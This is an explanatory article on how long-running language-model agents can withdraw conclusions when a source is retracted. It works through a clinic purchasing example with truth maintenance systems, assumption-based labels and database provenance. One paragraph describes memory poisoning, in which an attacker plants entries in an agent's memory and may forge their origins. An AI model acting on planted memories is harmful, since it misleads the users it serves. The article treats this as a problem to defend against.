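# Justification tracking in agent memory: withdrawing conclusions when their source is retracted

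## What goes wrong when a source is retracted but its conclusions stay?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads documents, calls tools such as search engines or purchasing systems, and works towards a goal, sometimes for months. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, and anything it needs to take into account must be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. A long-running agent therefore needs a store outside the model, called its long-term memory. Each entry in this memory is a fact, a summary, a plan or a learned procedure. Justification tracking means recording with an entry what it is based on, so that when a source turns out to be worthless, the agent can find the conclusions that depended on it and withdraw them.

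### What an agent's memory holds

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. When the agent receives an input, such as a user's message or a tool's output, it fetches some entries from the store. The model picks an action based on the input, those entries and the current goals, and the agent then writes to the store again. Because stored entries affect the agent's later decisions, and those decisions determine what it writes next, a single bad entry can do harm long after the agent wrote it.

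An agent has to select which memories to read, because the store soon outgrows the model's context window. *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment with simulated villagers, set a pattern for doing this. The program scored each entry on how recently the agent had last used it, how important the model had rated it when it was written (1 for brushing teeth, 10 for a break-up), and how similar its meaning was to the current situation. To measure similarity, the program converted each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and compared the vectors' directions, which are roughly the same for texts on similar subjects. It then added the three scores and put the highest-scoring entries that fit into the prompt. Most retrieval-based memories still work like this, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). None of the three scores depends on whether an entry is still well founded.

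Agents store conclusions as well as observations partly because conclusions can improve their choices. When a simulated villager named Klaus had only observations to draw on and was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often, though the two only ever met in passing. Once the program also let him store conclusions, including that he and Maria were each devoted to their research, he chose Maria. The program stored these conclusions with pointers to the records the model had cited for them. Storing results also spares an agent from repeating slow or expensive work, such as a security scan or a lab test. However, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, found agents acting on such results long after the grounds for them had failed.

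A derived entry is one that the agent produces from other entries. Derived entries make a long memory useful but also make a retraction hard to complete.

### A purchasing agent and a forged web page

Suppose a clinic has an agent that buys its equipment. The agent reads on a web page, W, that pumps from a company called Alder are certified, and it finds the same thing separately in a registry, R. It reads in an email, E, that the clinic buys only certified pumps, so it concludes that Alder is acceptable. Combining this with a price list, L, it concludes that Alder is the best choice and plans an order.

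| Entry | Content | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| a | Alder's pumps are certified | W alone, or R alone |
| b | The clinic buys only certified pumps | E |
| c | Alder is acceptable | a and b together |
| d | Alder is the best choice | c and L together |
| p | Plan: order from Alder | d |

As the right-hand column shows, either W or R is enough to support a, but c needs both a and b. A justification is a record that a particular set of items together supports an entry, so a has two justifications and c has one. A dependency edge is a stored link from an entry to another that depends on it. The descendants of a are c, d and p, the entries reached by following these edges from a.

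Now W turns out to be a forgery. With R in place, the agent should keep everything. One of a's two supports is gone but the other is intact, so c, d and p stand as before and the clinic should get its pumps. Cancelling the order would be over-withdrawal, which means giving up an entry that still has adequate support.

Without R, nothing supports a, so the agent withdraws a, then c, which depended on a, and then d and p. The email and the price list are unaffected, so it keeps b and the prices. Withdrawing c doesn't mean concluding that Alder is unacceptable. The agent should end up where it would have been if it had never read anything about Alder's certificate, and the sensible next step is to go and check.

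All of this assumes that R is independent of W. If the keeper of the registry copied the listing from W, retracting W also undermines R, and the agent can tell only if it knows where R's information came from.

### Why deletion and search both miss

If R exists, deleting a, the entry that came from W, discards a fact the agent still has good reason to hold. If R does not exist, deleting a still leaves the conclusions c, d and p in memory, because they are separate pieces of text. The sentence "Alder is the best choice" reads the same as before. On the day of the order, the agent will fetch d and p because they are the most relevant entries, and it will see a finished decision with no sign that anything is wrong.

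In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) used records of agents working on two benchmarks to test six existing memory systems. They deleted or corrected a source, or changed a tool's interface, and then checked how each system handled the summaries, cached outputs and procedures that depended on it. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries remained available for use, and over 92% of the agents' later actions drew on invalidated information. The entries remained because none of the six systems has a mechanism for finding what was derived from a retracted source.

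The evidence suggests that an agent will often fail to notice the problem by itself. In an experiment reported in *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers distorted values in an agent's memory and traced them through to its answers. Four fifths of the distortions were still in memory at the end of the dialogue, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When the model had to diagnose the fault without being told that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in two thirds of these cases. When it was told, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the record it had cited seemed to support the answer. The problem is worse if the memory has kept a conclusion but dropped its source. In tests described in *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model with such a memory either repeated the wrong inherited value or declined to answer, and giving it a true correction did not help.

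A more thorough clean-up would search the store for everything related to the retracted entry and remove that as well. But the search goes by meaning, whereas dependence comes from how an entry was derived. Du remarks that one can ask a store of vectors "what's most similar?" but not "what caused what?" A search for text resembling "Alder's pumps are certified" would give a high rank to a note that another maker's pumps are certified, even though that note is sound. It could easily miss p, which might read "send the order on Monday" and share almost no words with the retracted entry.

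Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a case in which an agent's memory entry about a hotel supports a claim, and that claim is used in a decision. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out on the date in question. The memory also contains an entry that is worded much like the outdated one but doesn't depend on it. A system that invalidates entries based on similar wording would demote this entry, while one that follows dependency edges would leave it alone.

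*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the reverse problem, finding the entries that support a given fact, whereas a retraction requires finding the entries that rest on it. The study scattered 456 secrets through long conversations. One message stated each secret outright, and several ordinary messages together implied it. With the outright statement deleted, a model given the surviving evidence could still recover 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. Deleting ten more messages found by each system's own search left 48% to 86% recoverable, although five well-chosen deletions would have been enough for any of the secrets. When a language model chose the ten from a list of twenty candidates, 39% to 76% remained recoverable. In a follow-up on some of the secrets, a longer list of candidates helped more than deleting all twenty on the original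 list, because the search had missed much of the evidence.

Even when a search finds the right entries, their relatedness to new information doesn't show whether they are still valid. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a traveller's later remark about trains leaves an existing itinerary unchanged, though the topic is the same, while a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination.

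### Reasons that rebut and reasons that undercut

The forgery of W is not evidence that Alder's pumps lack a certificate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls an argument "defeasible" if it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so that its premises can be true and its conclusion false. The step from "W lists Alder as certified" to "Alder is certified" is defeasible. Strictly, the step to c is too, since the email makes certification a condition of purchase and there may be other conditions.

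Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes two ways that further information can defeat such an argument. Suppose someone has concluded that all swans are white, and Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all of them are. His report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Then Simon, whom the person trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater, because it removes Herbert's report as a reason to believe that not all swans are white. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

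The news that W is forged is an undercutting reason, because it attacks the inference from W to a but not the inference from R. On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it, so a survives when R is there. A rebutting reason attacks the conclusion itself, so it counts against every defeasible argument for that conclusion. If the certifying body had written to say that it never certified Alder, R alone would not have been enough to keep a, because the letter would count against R's listing as much as W's. The agent would have one source on each side. When two equally reliable people disagree about whether it is raining, Pollock's advice is to believe neither until more is known.

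A memory that is revised only when a new entry contradicts an old one may well be revised after the certifier's letter, but not after the entry "W is a forgery", because that entry contradicts none of a, c, d and p.

### What sets a retraction off

Sometimes a stored conclusion becomes outdated because the world has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles to work and some months later mentions a broken leg. The later remark doesn't mention cycling, but it should change any commuting plan the assistant offers. On 400 scenarios like this, the best model tested in May 2026 answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Plans can go out of date too. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a facility that changes hands while a saved plan still names the old operator. The old entry was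 true at the time and is still the right answer to a question about the past, just as an order from May was a good order even if Alder's certificate lapsed in June.

If the source was wrong from the start, however, the conclusions never had the support they seemed to have, and the agent has reason to review what it did in May too. The fault may also lie in the agent's own memory. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) covers, among other faults, summaries that misstate their source but are worded just as confidently as accurate ones.

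Somebody may also have planted the entry. The same work describes a travel assistant whose memory contains a stranger's preference for hotels with an airport shuttle, though no step in the agent's own history produced it. Deliberate planting is known as memory poisoning. In that case, the attacker may have planted other entries besides the one discovered, and may also be able to write a credible but false origin for an entry. A forged page like W can fall into either category, depending on whether the forger meant to target the agent.

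### What the agent has to be able to do

Whatever the trigger, the agent first needs a record of its dependencies. When it writes c, it has to note that c came from a and b, because it can't recover that history from the text of c later. *MemTX* (2026), a design for undoing changes to agent memory, reports that derivations never get repaired if nobody recorded them.

It then has to work out which entries have lost support. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that recovery should cover all discoverable descendants, not just the original record. All of them should be checked, but only those that have lost support should be withdrawn. With R in place, for example, c, d and p are all descendants of a, but none of them should be withdrawn. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) treats how reliably memory systems can carry out this kind of propagation as an open question.

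After an entry is withdrawn, someone still has to repair or stop whatever depended on it. *StateWise* (2026) compares agents that worked from a correct memory record, a corrupted one, and none at all, and finds that removing the bad record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed to finish the task. The clinic still needs pumps, so somebody has to look Alder up in a registry or consider another maker. If the order has already gone out, changing p in memory will not cancel it.

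## How does a truth maintenance system withdraw a conclusion?

A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that stores justifications and works out which beliefs currently have support. The idea developed at MIT in the 1970s, and Jon Doyle's 1979 paper *A Truth Maintenance System* gave it its classic form. Doyle's version is now called a justification-based TMS, or JTMS. It keeps one current set of beliefs and relabels it after each change. For the clinic's purchasing agent, it would work out which of a, c, d and p still have support once the agent learns that W is a forgery.

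### From circuit analysis to a separate program

The method grew out of a circuit-analysis program that Stallman and Sussman (1976) described in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*. The program applied rules to a database of facts about a circuit. Each time a rule produced a new fact, the program stored a justification with it, naming the rule and the facts the rule had used. Users could read these justifications to see how the program had reached its answer, and the program used them to recover from wrong guesses.

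Suppose such a program has made ten guesses, each between two options, and then reaches a contradiction that depends only on the second and fifth. A program that backtracks in order of time changes the tenth guess first, then the ninth, and tries all 32 combinations of the last five guesses before it changes the fifth. Stallman and Sussman's program instead followed the justifications back from the contradiction and reconsidered only the guesses that had led to it. They called this dependency-directed backtracking. Doyle (1976), in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, also points out that once the program has recorded that two guesses can't both be right, it can skip every later combination that contains both.

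Doyle proposed turning this record-keeping into a general system that other programs could use. In the resulting design, a problem solver draws the inferences, and the TMS stores them and keeps the labels up to date. According to *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of Temple University course notes, the problem solver can have the TMS create a node for a sentence, record a justification, or retract an assumption. It can also request a node's label and the reasons behind it, and the TMS alerts it when a contradiction arises. *An Assumption Based TMS* describes the store as a cache, because the problem solver never has to repeat an inference. In an agent like the clinic's, the language model and the code around it would be the problem solver.

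The TMS does not interpret the sentences it stores. It treats "Alder's pumps are certified" and "Alder's pumps are not certified" as unrelated nodes until the problem solver adds a justification that derives a contradiction from the pair. A JTMS could therefore hold a language model's free-text entries as easily as facts about circuits.

### Nodes and support lists

Each node is labeled IN if its sentence currently has support and OUT if it doesn't. OUT does not mean false. In Doyle's 1976 scheme, a sentence and its negation have separate nodes, so "Alder is acceptable" and "Alder is not acceptable" can both be OUT, which represents not knowing whether Alder is acceptable.

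The usual kind of justification in a JTMS is a support list. It has an in-list, an out-list and a consequent. Doyle's 1979 paper described the labelling procedure only informally, and Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-Based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*, restates it in exact terms. Beck writes a justification as

⟨I | O → c⟩

where I is the in-list, O the out-list and c the consequent. The justification is valid when every node in I is IN and every node in O is OUT. If both lists are empty it is always valid, and its consequent is a premise.

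The pump example needs six justifications, all with empty out-lists for now. The four sources W, R, E and L are premises.

| Justification | In-list | Consequent |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | W | a (Alder's pumps are certified) |
| J2 | R | a |
| J3 | E | b (the clinic buys only certified pumps) |
| J4 | a, b | c (Alder is acceptable) |
| J5 | c, L | d (Alder is the best choice) |
| J6 | d | p (order from Alder) |

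A correct labelling must be both closed and founded. It is closed if the consequent of every valid justification is IN. It is founded if all the IN nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. With all four sources in place, the order W, R, E, L, a, b, c, d, p meets this condition. Beck calls a labelling with both properties admissible.

The TMS also marks one valid justification for each IN node as its current support. For each OUT node, it records what makes each justification fail. This saves work later, because a node's label can change only if something in its recorded support changes.

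### Retracting W, then R

Suppose J1 is the current support of a when the problem solver retracts W. In Beck's version of the algorithm, the TMS first collects every node whose current support leads back to W, namely a, c, d and p. It then erases the labels of these nodes and of W, and marks all five as unknown. It leaves b, E and L unchanged because W plays no part in their support.

The TMS then goes through the unknown nodes. Whenever it labels a node, it looks at the unknown nodes that depend on it. W has no justification left, so it is labeled OUT, and J1 is no longer valid. R is still IN, so J2 is valid, and node a is labeled IN again with J2 as its new support. With a and b both IN, c is also labeled IN again, followed by d and p. The plan to order from Alder stands, and the only lasting changes are that W is OUT and that a now depends on R.

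If a's current support had been J2 from the start, the TMS would have changed only W's label, from IN to OUT.

Now suppose the registry also turns out to be worthless, and the problem solver retracts R. The labels of a, c, d and p become unknown again. This time J1 and J2 both fail, so a goes OUT. That makes J4 fail, so c goes OUT, and d and p then go OUT too.

| Node | At the start | W retracted | W and R retracted |
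|---|---|---|---|
| W | IN | OUT | OUT |
| R | IN | IN | OUT |
| E, L, b | IN | IN | IN |
| a | IN, from W | IN, from R | OUT |
| c, d, p | IN | IN | OUT |

The TMS has withdrawn c, d and p, but their text is still in the store, along with J4, J5 and J6. If the registry proves sound, one relabelling restores the whole chain with no new reasoning. However, the store only grows. *Scaling up Logic-Based Truth Maintenance Systems via Fact Garbage Collection* (1996) reports that this made performance unacceptable in teaching software where students explore many alternatives, and gives an algorithm for discarding stored facts while keeping the ability to explain conclusions.

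### When a conclusion ends up supporting itself

An agent can be misled by rereading its own notes. Suppose it writes a note N from c, saying "Alder passed our acceptance check". Some weeks later it rereads N and cites it as evidence for a, since the clinic accepts only certified pumps. The network now contains two more justifications, one from c to N and one from N to a.

A simple memory might handle retractions by counting each entry's supports and withdrawing the entry when its count reaches zero. Here a starts with three supports, W, R and N. Retracting W and R leaves only N, which rests on c, which in turn rests on a. Every entry in this ring still has a support, so no count reaches zero, and the agent keeps planning to buy Alder's pumps because of its own note. Programs that free computer memory by counting references have the same flaw.

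The TMS avoids this by erasing labels before it looks for support. Once R is gone, the nodes a, c, N, d and p are all unknown. J1 and J2 fail outright. The justification from N is undecided because N is unknown, N depends on c, and c depends on a. When the TMS can settle nothing more, it takes the remaining nodes in turn and labels a node IN only if one of its justifications has an in-list whose members are all IN already. No node in the ring passes this test, so a goes OUT and the others follow. The ring fails the founded condition because, in any sequence, a would have to come after N, N after c, and c after a.

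According to Doyle, the circuit-analysis researchers found that storing a single derivation per fact, as some other systems did, allowed backtracking to leave facts supporting one another in a circle. Their program therefore kept every derivation it found. Whenever a fact went OUT, the program searched for a non-circular derivation of every fact in the database, a process the researchers called fact garbage collection. Doyle saw that most of this work was unnecessary, since only facts whose support might be affected need checking. Checking only those facts saves an agent with a large memory a good deal of work, provided that the retracted entry has few descendants.

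### Believing a source unless something discredits it

So far W has been a premise that the problem solver takes away. Beck notes that Doyle's original system had no explicit operation for removing a justification, and adds one. But a JTMS can also retract a source by adding information, and this is where the out-list comes in. Let X be the node "W is discredited". Instead of making W a premise, the problem solver gives it the justification

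⟨∅ | X → W⟩

where ∅ is an empty list. W is IN for as long as X is OUT. When the report of the forgery arrives, the problem solver records it as a justification for X. X comes IN, W goes OUT, and the relabelling runs as before. If the report later proves mistaken, X loses its support and W comes back. The retraction has a reason on file, and the agent can retract that reason too.

Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, called this a non-monotonic dependency system, meaning that a new belief such as X can remove conclusions as well as add them. In a monotonic system, new beliefs can only add conclusions.

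The 1976 proposal includes a default called PRESUMABLY, which keeps a sentence IN unless its negation is IN. If a were held by PRESUMABLY, it would go OUT given a rebutting reason, such as a letter denying the certificate, but not given an undercutting one, such as the news that W is forged. To handle undercutting reasons, the network needs a node like X in an out-list somewhere between W and a.

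Doyle also used defaults to rank choices. The first choice is IN unless its negation is IN. The second is IN only if the negation of the first is IN and its own negation isn't. If the clinic's agent ranked suppliers this way, losing the certificate would not by itself make the second supplier IN, because nothing has established that Alder is the wrong choice. The problem solver would have to add a justification for ruling out a supplier when its certificate is missing.

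In another of Doyle's examples, a program has to answer whether any Greek is fallible. It sets up a goal for the question and subgoals for its parts, and each stays IN only while something still requires it. Once the program has derived that Socrates is fallible and combined this with the fact that he is Greek, the question is answered and all the goals go OUT. The conclusion that Socrates is fallible stays IN because it depends on the fact that he is human and the rule that humans are fallible. If an agent listed its current task among the reasons for a finding, it would lose the finding when it closed the task.

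### Clearing a contradiction

Suppose the certifying body now writes that it never certified Alder. Let K be the node for this letter. The agent believes each of K, W and R unless something discredits it. K supports the negation of a, so a and its negation are both IN, and the TMS has to resolve the contradiction.

It traces the current support of both sides back to the defaults they depend on. If a currently rests on W, these are W and K. The TMS records that W and K cannot stand together, and then it has to choose one to drop. It can't simply erase a default. As *An Assumption Based TMS* explains, it looks for a missing justification whose addition would remove the contradiction. To drop W, it supplies a reason for X, the node in W's out-list:

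⟨K, G | ∅ → X⟩

Here G is the record that W and K conflict. X comes IN and W goes OUT. But R still supports a, so a comes back IN, and so does the contradiction, which now depends on R and K. The TMS now has to drop either R or K. If it drops R, then a, c, d and p go OUT and the plan to order is withdrawn. If it drops K, the justification for X fails because K was part of it. W then comes back IN, a has both its supports again, and the plan stands.

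One choice cancels a purchase and the other disregards the certifying body, and the justifications give no reason to prefer either. Pollock advised believing neither of two equally reliable witnesses who disagree, but this procedure discredits one default and leaves the other in place. The Temple University notes suggest that the problem solver could show the user the conflicting set and ask what to retract. In their example, three murder suspects each have an alibi: a hotel registration, a brother-in-law's word, and a newsreel showing the third suspect at a ski resort. These alibis conflict with the assumption that one of the three is guilty. The TMS can list the beliefs involved, but deciding which is weakest takes some knowledge of how reliable hotel records and relatives' testimony are.

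Beck points out that the added justifications can also produce labellings that were not admissible in the original network, and leaves the backtracking procedure out of the formal account for this reason. In the example, X can come IN although nobody has reported anything wrong with W. An agent that later explains why it stopped trusting W should be able to distinguish a report of forgery from a choice its own software made to restore consistency.

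### Networks with several labellings, or none

If every out-list is empty, there is exactly one admissible labelling. The TMS can find it by starting with the premises, adding whatever they support, and stopping when nothing new follows. If some out-lists are not empty, there may be several admissible labellings or none.

Take two web pages, V and W, each of which denounces the other as a fake. The agent believes W unless V is IN, and V unless W is IN:

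⟨∅ | V → W⟩ and ⟨∅ | W → V⟩

Labelling W IN and V OUT is admissible, and so is the reverse. Labelling both OUT fails the closed condition, because each justification would then be valid. Labelling both IN is also inadmissible, because neither node would have a valid justification. The page the agent believes can therefore depend on the order in which the TMS visits the nodes.

Now suppose that W carries a notice saying that everything on the site is invented, and the agent uses the notice to discredit W:

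⟨∅ | X → W⟩ and ⟨W | ∅ → X⟩

No labelling works, because if W is IN, then X is IN and W should be OUT, but if W is OUT, then X has no support and W should be IN. Beck shows that Doyle's algorithm never stops on a network of this form, because it keeps resetting both nodes to unknown. The algorithm does stop on a smaller network, in which a node x is IN only if x itself is OUT, but it wrongly labels x IN. Both networks are odd loops, meaning that the path from a node back to itself passes through an odd number of out-lists.

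In 1976 Doyle was not worried about networks with no labelling, because he had been unable to construct a natural example of one. An agent that reads arbitrary web pages could encounter one on any satirical news site. One solution is to record "the agent read this notice on W" and "what W says is reliable" as separate nodes. The first is a fact about the agent's history, so it stays IN whatever happens to W. If X depends on that node, the loop disappears and W goes OUT.

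The algorithm can also run forever even when a correct labelling exists. In one of Beck's examples, it labels a node OUT because a second node that could support it is still unknown. It then finds that the second node should be IN, which removes the reason for the first label, so it resets both. If it keeps visiting them in the same order, it repeats this cycle forever. Beck shuffles the order so that the algorithm eventually starts with the right node.

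### How hard relabelling can get

Charles Elkan proved in 1990 that a JTMS solves a problem from logic programming. The justification ⟨a, b | x → c⟩ translates into the rule "c if a and b and not x". A whole network translates into a logic program, and the network's admissible labellings are exactly the program's answer sets, also known as stable models. Beck adds that this correspondence holds for the definition of an admissible labelling but not for Doyle's algorithm when there are odd loops, as the two examples above illustrate.

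Elkan also proved that deciding whether a network has an admissible labelling is NP-complete. Checking a proposed labelling is quick, but every known method of finding one takes time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. The decision is still NP-complete when the problem solver adds just one justification to a network whose admissible labelling is already known.

The purely monotonic case is far easier. The TMS gives each justification a counter for the nodes in its in-list that are not yet IN. When a node comes IN, the TMS subtracts one from the counter of every justification that lists it, and when a counter reaches zero, it labels the consequent IN. Any node not labelled IN by the end is OUT. Each item in each in-list is processed at most once, so the running time is proportional to the total length of the justifications. The pump network, including the note N, takes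 ten subtractions. Unlike counting supports, this method is safe because it builds up from the premises, so the nodes in the ring of a, c and N cannot come IN unless W or R is IN. After a retraction, the TMS needs to repeat the procedure only for the nodes it has reset.

An agent's memory can use out-lists and still keep computation this low, because the slow cases all involve a loop that passes through an out-list. Without such a loop, the TMS can first label the nodes that record which sources are discredited, then treat those labels as fixed while it labels the nodes that rest on the sources. A loop forms when a report that discredits a source depends on conclusions drawn from that same source, as with the satirical site, or when sources discredit each other.

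### What the problem solver has to report

None of this helps if the justifications are wrong. The TMS has no means of checking whether c really came from a and b, and it labels the network it has. In the pump example, small errors in reporting would have these effects:

| True dependence | What the agent reports | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| c rests on a and b together | c rests on b | c stays IN after a goes OUT |
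| c rests on a and b together | c rests on a alone, or on b alone | c stays IN after a goes OUT |
| a rests on W alone, or on R alone | a rests on W and R together | Retracting W withdraws a, although R is enough |
| c rests on a and b together | c rests on a, b and an unrelated entry | Retracting the unrelated entry withdraws c |
| R copied its listing from W | R is an independent source | a stays IN after the agent retracts W |

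Three of these errors leave the agent relying on a conclusion that has lost its support, and the other two make it withdraw conclusions that are still supported. The labelling can be admissible in each case, so the TMS may not flag the error.

The justifications in Stallman and Sussman's program were accurate because the program recorded the rule and the facts it used to derive each new fact. A language model produces a conclusion after reading a prompt that may contain dozens of entries, and its output does not show which of them it used. An agent built on such a model has to get its justifications some other way, for instance by asking the model for its reasons or by logging what was in the prompt.

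## Can an agent know in advance what would survive the loss of each source?

A JTMS labels beliefs for one set of trusted sources at a time, so an agent has to retract W and relabel to find out what depended on it. An assumption-based TMS (ATMS) stores every minimal set of assumptions that would support each belief. The agent can check those sets to see which beliefs would survive the loss of a source before it has any reason to doubt that source. Johan de Kleer set out the design in *An Assumption Based TMS* (1986).

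De Kleer had been writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts how the circuit should behave, and compares the predictions with measurements. If they disagree, some component is faulty, but there may be several candidates. To choose the most informative measurement next, the program has to keep incompatible explanations at once, and a JTMS allows only one at a time.

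### Environments and labels

An assumption in an ATMS is a decision to rely on something. The purchasing agent makes four, to rely on the web page W, the registry R, the email E and the price list L. An environment is a set of assumptions, such as {W, E}. A node holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions through the recorded justifications. The entry c (Alder is acceptable) holds in {W, E}. It also holds in {W, E, L}, because an extra assumption cannot undo a derivation in the basic ATMS, which has no out-lists.

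De Kleer calls an environment a nogood if a contradiction follows from it. A node's label is a list of environments, and the ATMS makes sure that every label has four properties.

| Property | Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The node follows from each listed environment | The agent keeps c after losing E, because the label of c includes {W} |
| Consistent | No listed environment is a nogood | The agent combines two sources that contradict each other |
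| Complete | Every consistent environment in which the node holds contains a listed one | The agent withdraws a after losing W, because the label of a omits {R} |
| Minimal | No listed environment contains another | The price list appears to matter to Alder's certificate |

### How the ATMS computes a label

Suppose the problem solver adds a justification that derives c from a and b. The ATMS merges each environment in the label of a with each environment in the label of b. It adds the results to any environments that c has from other justifications. Then it deletes every environment that contains a nogood or a smaller environment in the combined set. If the label of c has changed, the ATMS repeats the procedure for the nodes that depend on c.

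In the pump example, a has the label {W}, {R}, because either listing is enough, and b has the label {E}. Merging gives {W, E} and {R, E} for c. Adding the price list gives {W, E, L} and {R, E, L} for d, and the plan p has the same label as d.

The agent's own note N rests on c, and the agent later cites N as evidence for a. This does no harm here. N has the same label as c, {W, E} and {R, E}. When the ATMS passes these sets on to a, it deletes them because they contain {W} and {R}, which are already in a's label. The label of a therefore stays the same, and the update stops.

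### Retraction as a lookup

An entry survives the loss of a source if at least one environment in its label does not include that source. The agent can therefore draw up this table on the day it plans the order:

| Entry | Label | Without W | Without R | Without E | Without L | Without W and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | {W}, {R} | stays | stays | stays | stays | goes |
| b | {E} | stays | stays | goes | stays | stays |
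| c | {W, E}, {R, E} | stays | stays | goes | stays | goes |
| d, p | {W, E, L}, {R, E, L} | stays | stays | goes | goes | goes |

The table also shows which sources are most worth checking. The plan would survive the loss of W but not the loss of the email or the price list, which appear in both of its environments. Before spending the clinic's money, the agent would gain more from confirming the purchasing policy than from finding a third page that lists Alder as certified.

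Each lookup takes very little computing. De Kleer's program stores an environment as a row of bits, one for each assumption. With the order W, R, E, L, the environment {R, E} is 0110. If the agent has stopped trusting W, the set of distrusted sources is 1000. The two rows have no 1 in the same position, so {R, E} is intact. The environment {W, E} is 1010, which has a 1 in the same position as 1000, so it fails.

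An agent can leave the labels unchanged and take W off its list of trusted sources, then put W back if the report of the forgery turns out to be mistaken. De Kleer retracts an assumption permanently by declaring it a nogood, in this case {W}, and the ATMS then removes every environment containing W from every label. Reversing that takes a lot of computation because the program has to work out again which environments it deleted, so the list is the better choice for an agent that may hear more about W.

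Nogoods are more useful for contradictions. When the certifying body wrote that it had never certified Alder, the JTMS had to discredit either the letter K or the listings. An ATMS treats K as another assumption and records two nogoods, {W, K} and {R, K}. The labels in the table don't change, since none includes K. The agent can see that the plan has support if it trusts the listings but not if it trusts the letter. It still has to decide which to trust before it orders, but it can wait until then.

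### If the registry copied the web page

Now suppose the keeper of the registry took Alder's listing from W. The registry's listing then depends on W, so the route to a through R needs both W and R. Its environment, {W, R}, contains {W}, so the ATMS deletes it, and the label of a shrinks to {W}. The labels of c and d shrink to {W, E} and {W, E, L}. The backup disappears from the table because it was never independent support.

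The agent may not learn about the copying until long after it has stored R as a separate source. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that the problem solver might want to take back. Here that assumption would be I, "the registry did its own checking", and the label of a would become {W}, {R, I}. When the agent learns of the copying, it stops relying on I, so {R, I} no longer supports a, but R can still support other conclusions.

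Copying between sources is a problem for anything that learns from the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, describes how a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines each spread across many sources. According to *Scaling up Copy Detection*, by Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), copying is also prevalent in the databases behind websites, and allowing for it makes programs significantly better at picking the true value when sources conflict. However, the detection methods they set out to improve could make picking that value 10 to 100 times slower. Shared mistakes can help reveal copying. If the registry and W misspell the pump's model number in the same way, one probably copied the other, whereas two careful sources would agree on a correct number anyway.

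### What the labels cost

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, which is too many to work with except in trivial cases, according to the Temple University notes. Two observations in the notes make an ATMS feasible. First, a node that holds in an environment also holds in every environment containing it, so the label needs to list only the minimal environments. Second, any environment containing a nogood is also a nogood, so a nogood of two assumptions rules out a quarter of all environments. De Kleer considered the method practical with 1,000 assumptions in problems where most environments are inconsistent and can be ruled out by small nogoods.

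An agent's memory is a less favourable case, because most of its sources don't contradict one another, so there are few nogoods to prune environments with. Suppose a conclusion needs ten facts and each fact has two independent sources. Each minimal environment includes one source for each fact, so the label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments. With twenty facts it contains over a million. A JTMS would store only 41 justifications for the twenty-fact case, two for each fact and one for the conclusion.

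The ATMS could keep only the smallest or most reliable environments. The labels would still be sound, so the agent would not keep a conclusion that had lost all its support. But they would no longer be complete, so the agent might withdraw a conclusion that a discarded environment still supported.

De Kleer recommends a conventional TMS for problems where one solution is enough and an ATMS for those that call for all solutions. A purchasing agent usually acts on a single view of which sources are sound, and retractions are rare, so a JTMS is normally the better choice. It also supports defaults and out-lists, which the basic ATMS lacks. A JTMS can also determine what would survive the loss of each source by retracting the sources one at a time on a copy of the network. Without out-lists, this takes 1,000 quick passes for 1,000 sources. An ATMS is worth its overhead when the agent has to consider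 many combinations of losses or keeps switching between rival views of a dispute.

### The same calculation in databases

Database researchers arrived at a similar record from a different direction. The result of a database query is a table computed from other tables, and its users may want to know which input rows produced each output row. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, attach an algebraic expression to every output row. Addition joins alternatives, and multiplication joins inputs that the query used together. For the pump example:

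a = W + R

c = E(W + R) = EW + ER

d = LE(W + R)

To retract W, the program sets W to zero. This removes every term containing W, so c becomes ER. If the program also retracts R, c becomes zero and the agent withdraws it.

A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic but need not allow subtraction. The same expression can be evaluated in different semirings. With true and false as the values, "or" as addition and "and" as multiplication, it shows whether c has support. With whole numbers, setting W, R and E to 1 gives 2, the number of ways to derive c. Green and his co-authors proved that, for queries built from selecting, combining and merging tables, substituting values into the finished expression gives the same result as running the query on inputs that had those values from the start. Setting W to zero afterwards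 therefore gives the same result as if W had never been in the database, which is also what the purchasing agent needs. In slides presented in June 2007, Green and colleagues listed the propagation of deletions, and rules for trusting data according to its provenance, as their interests in a data-sharing project called ORCHESTRA.

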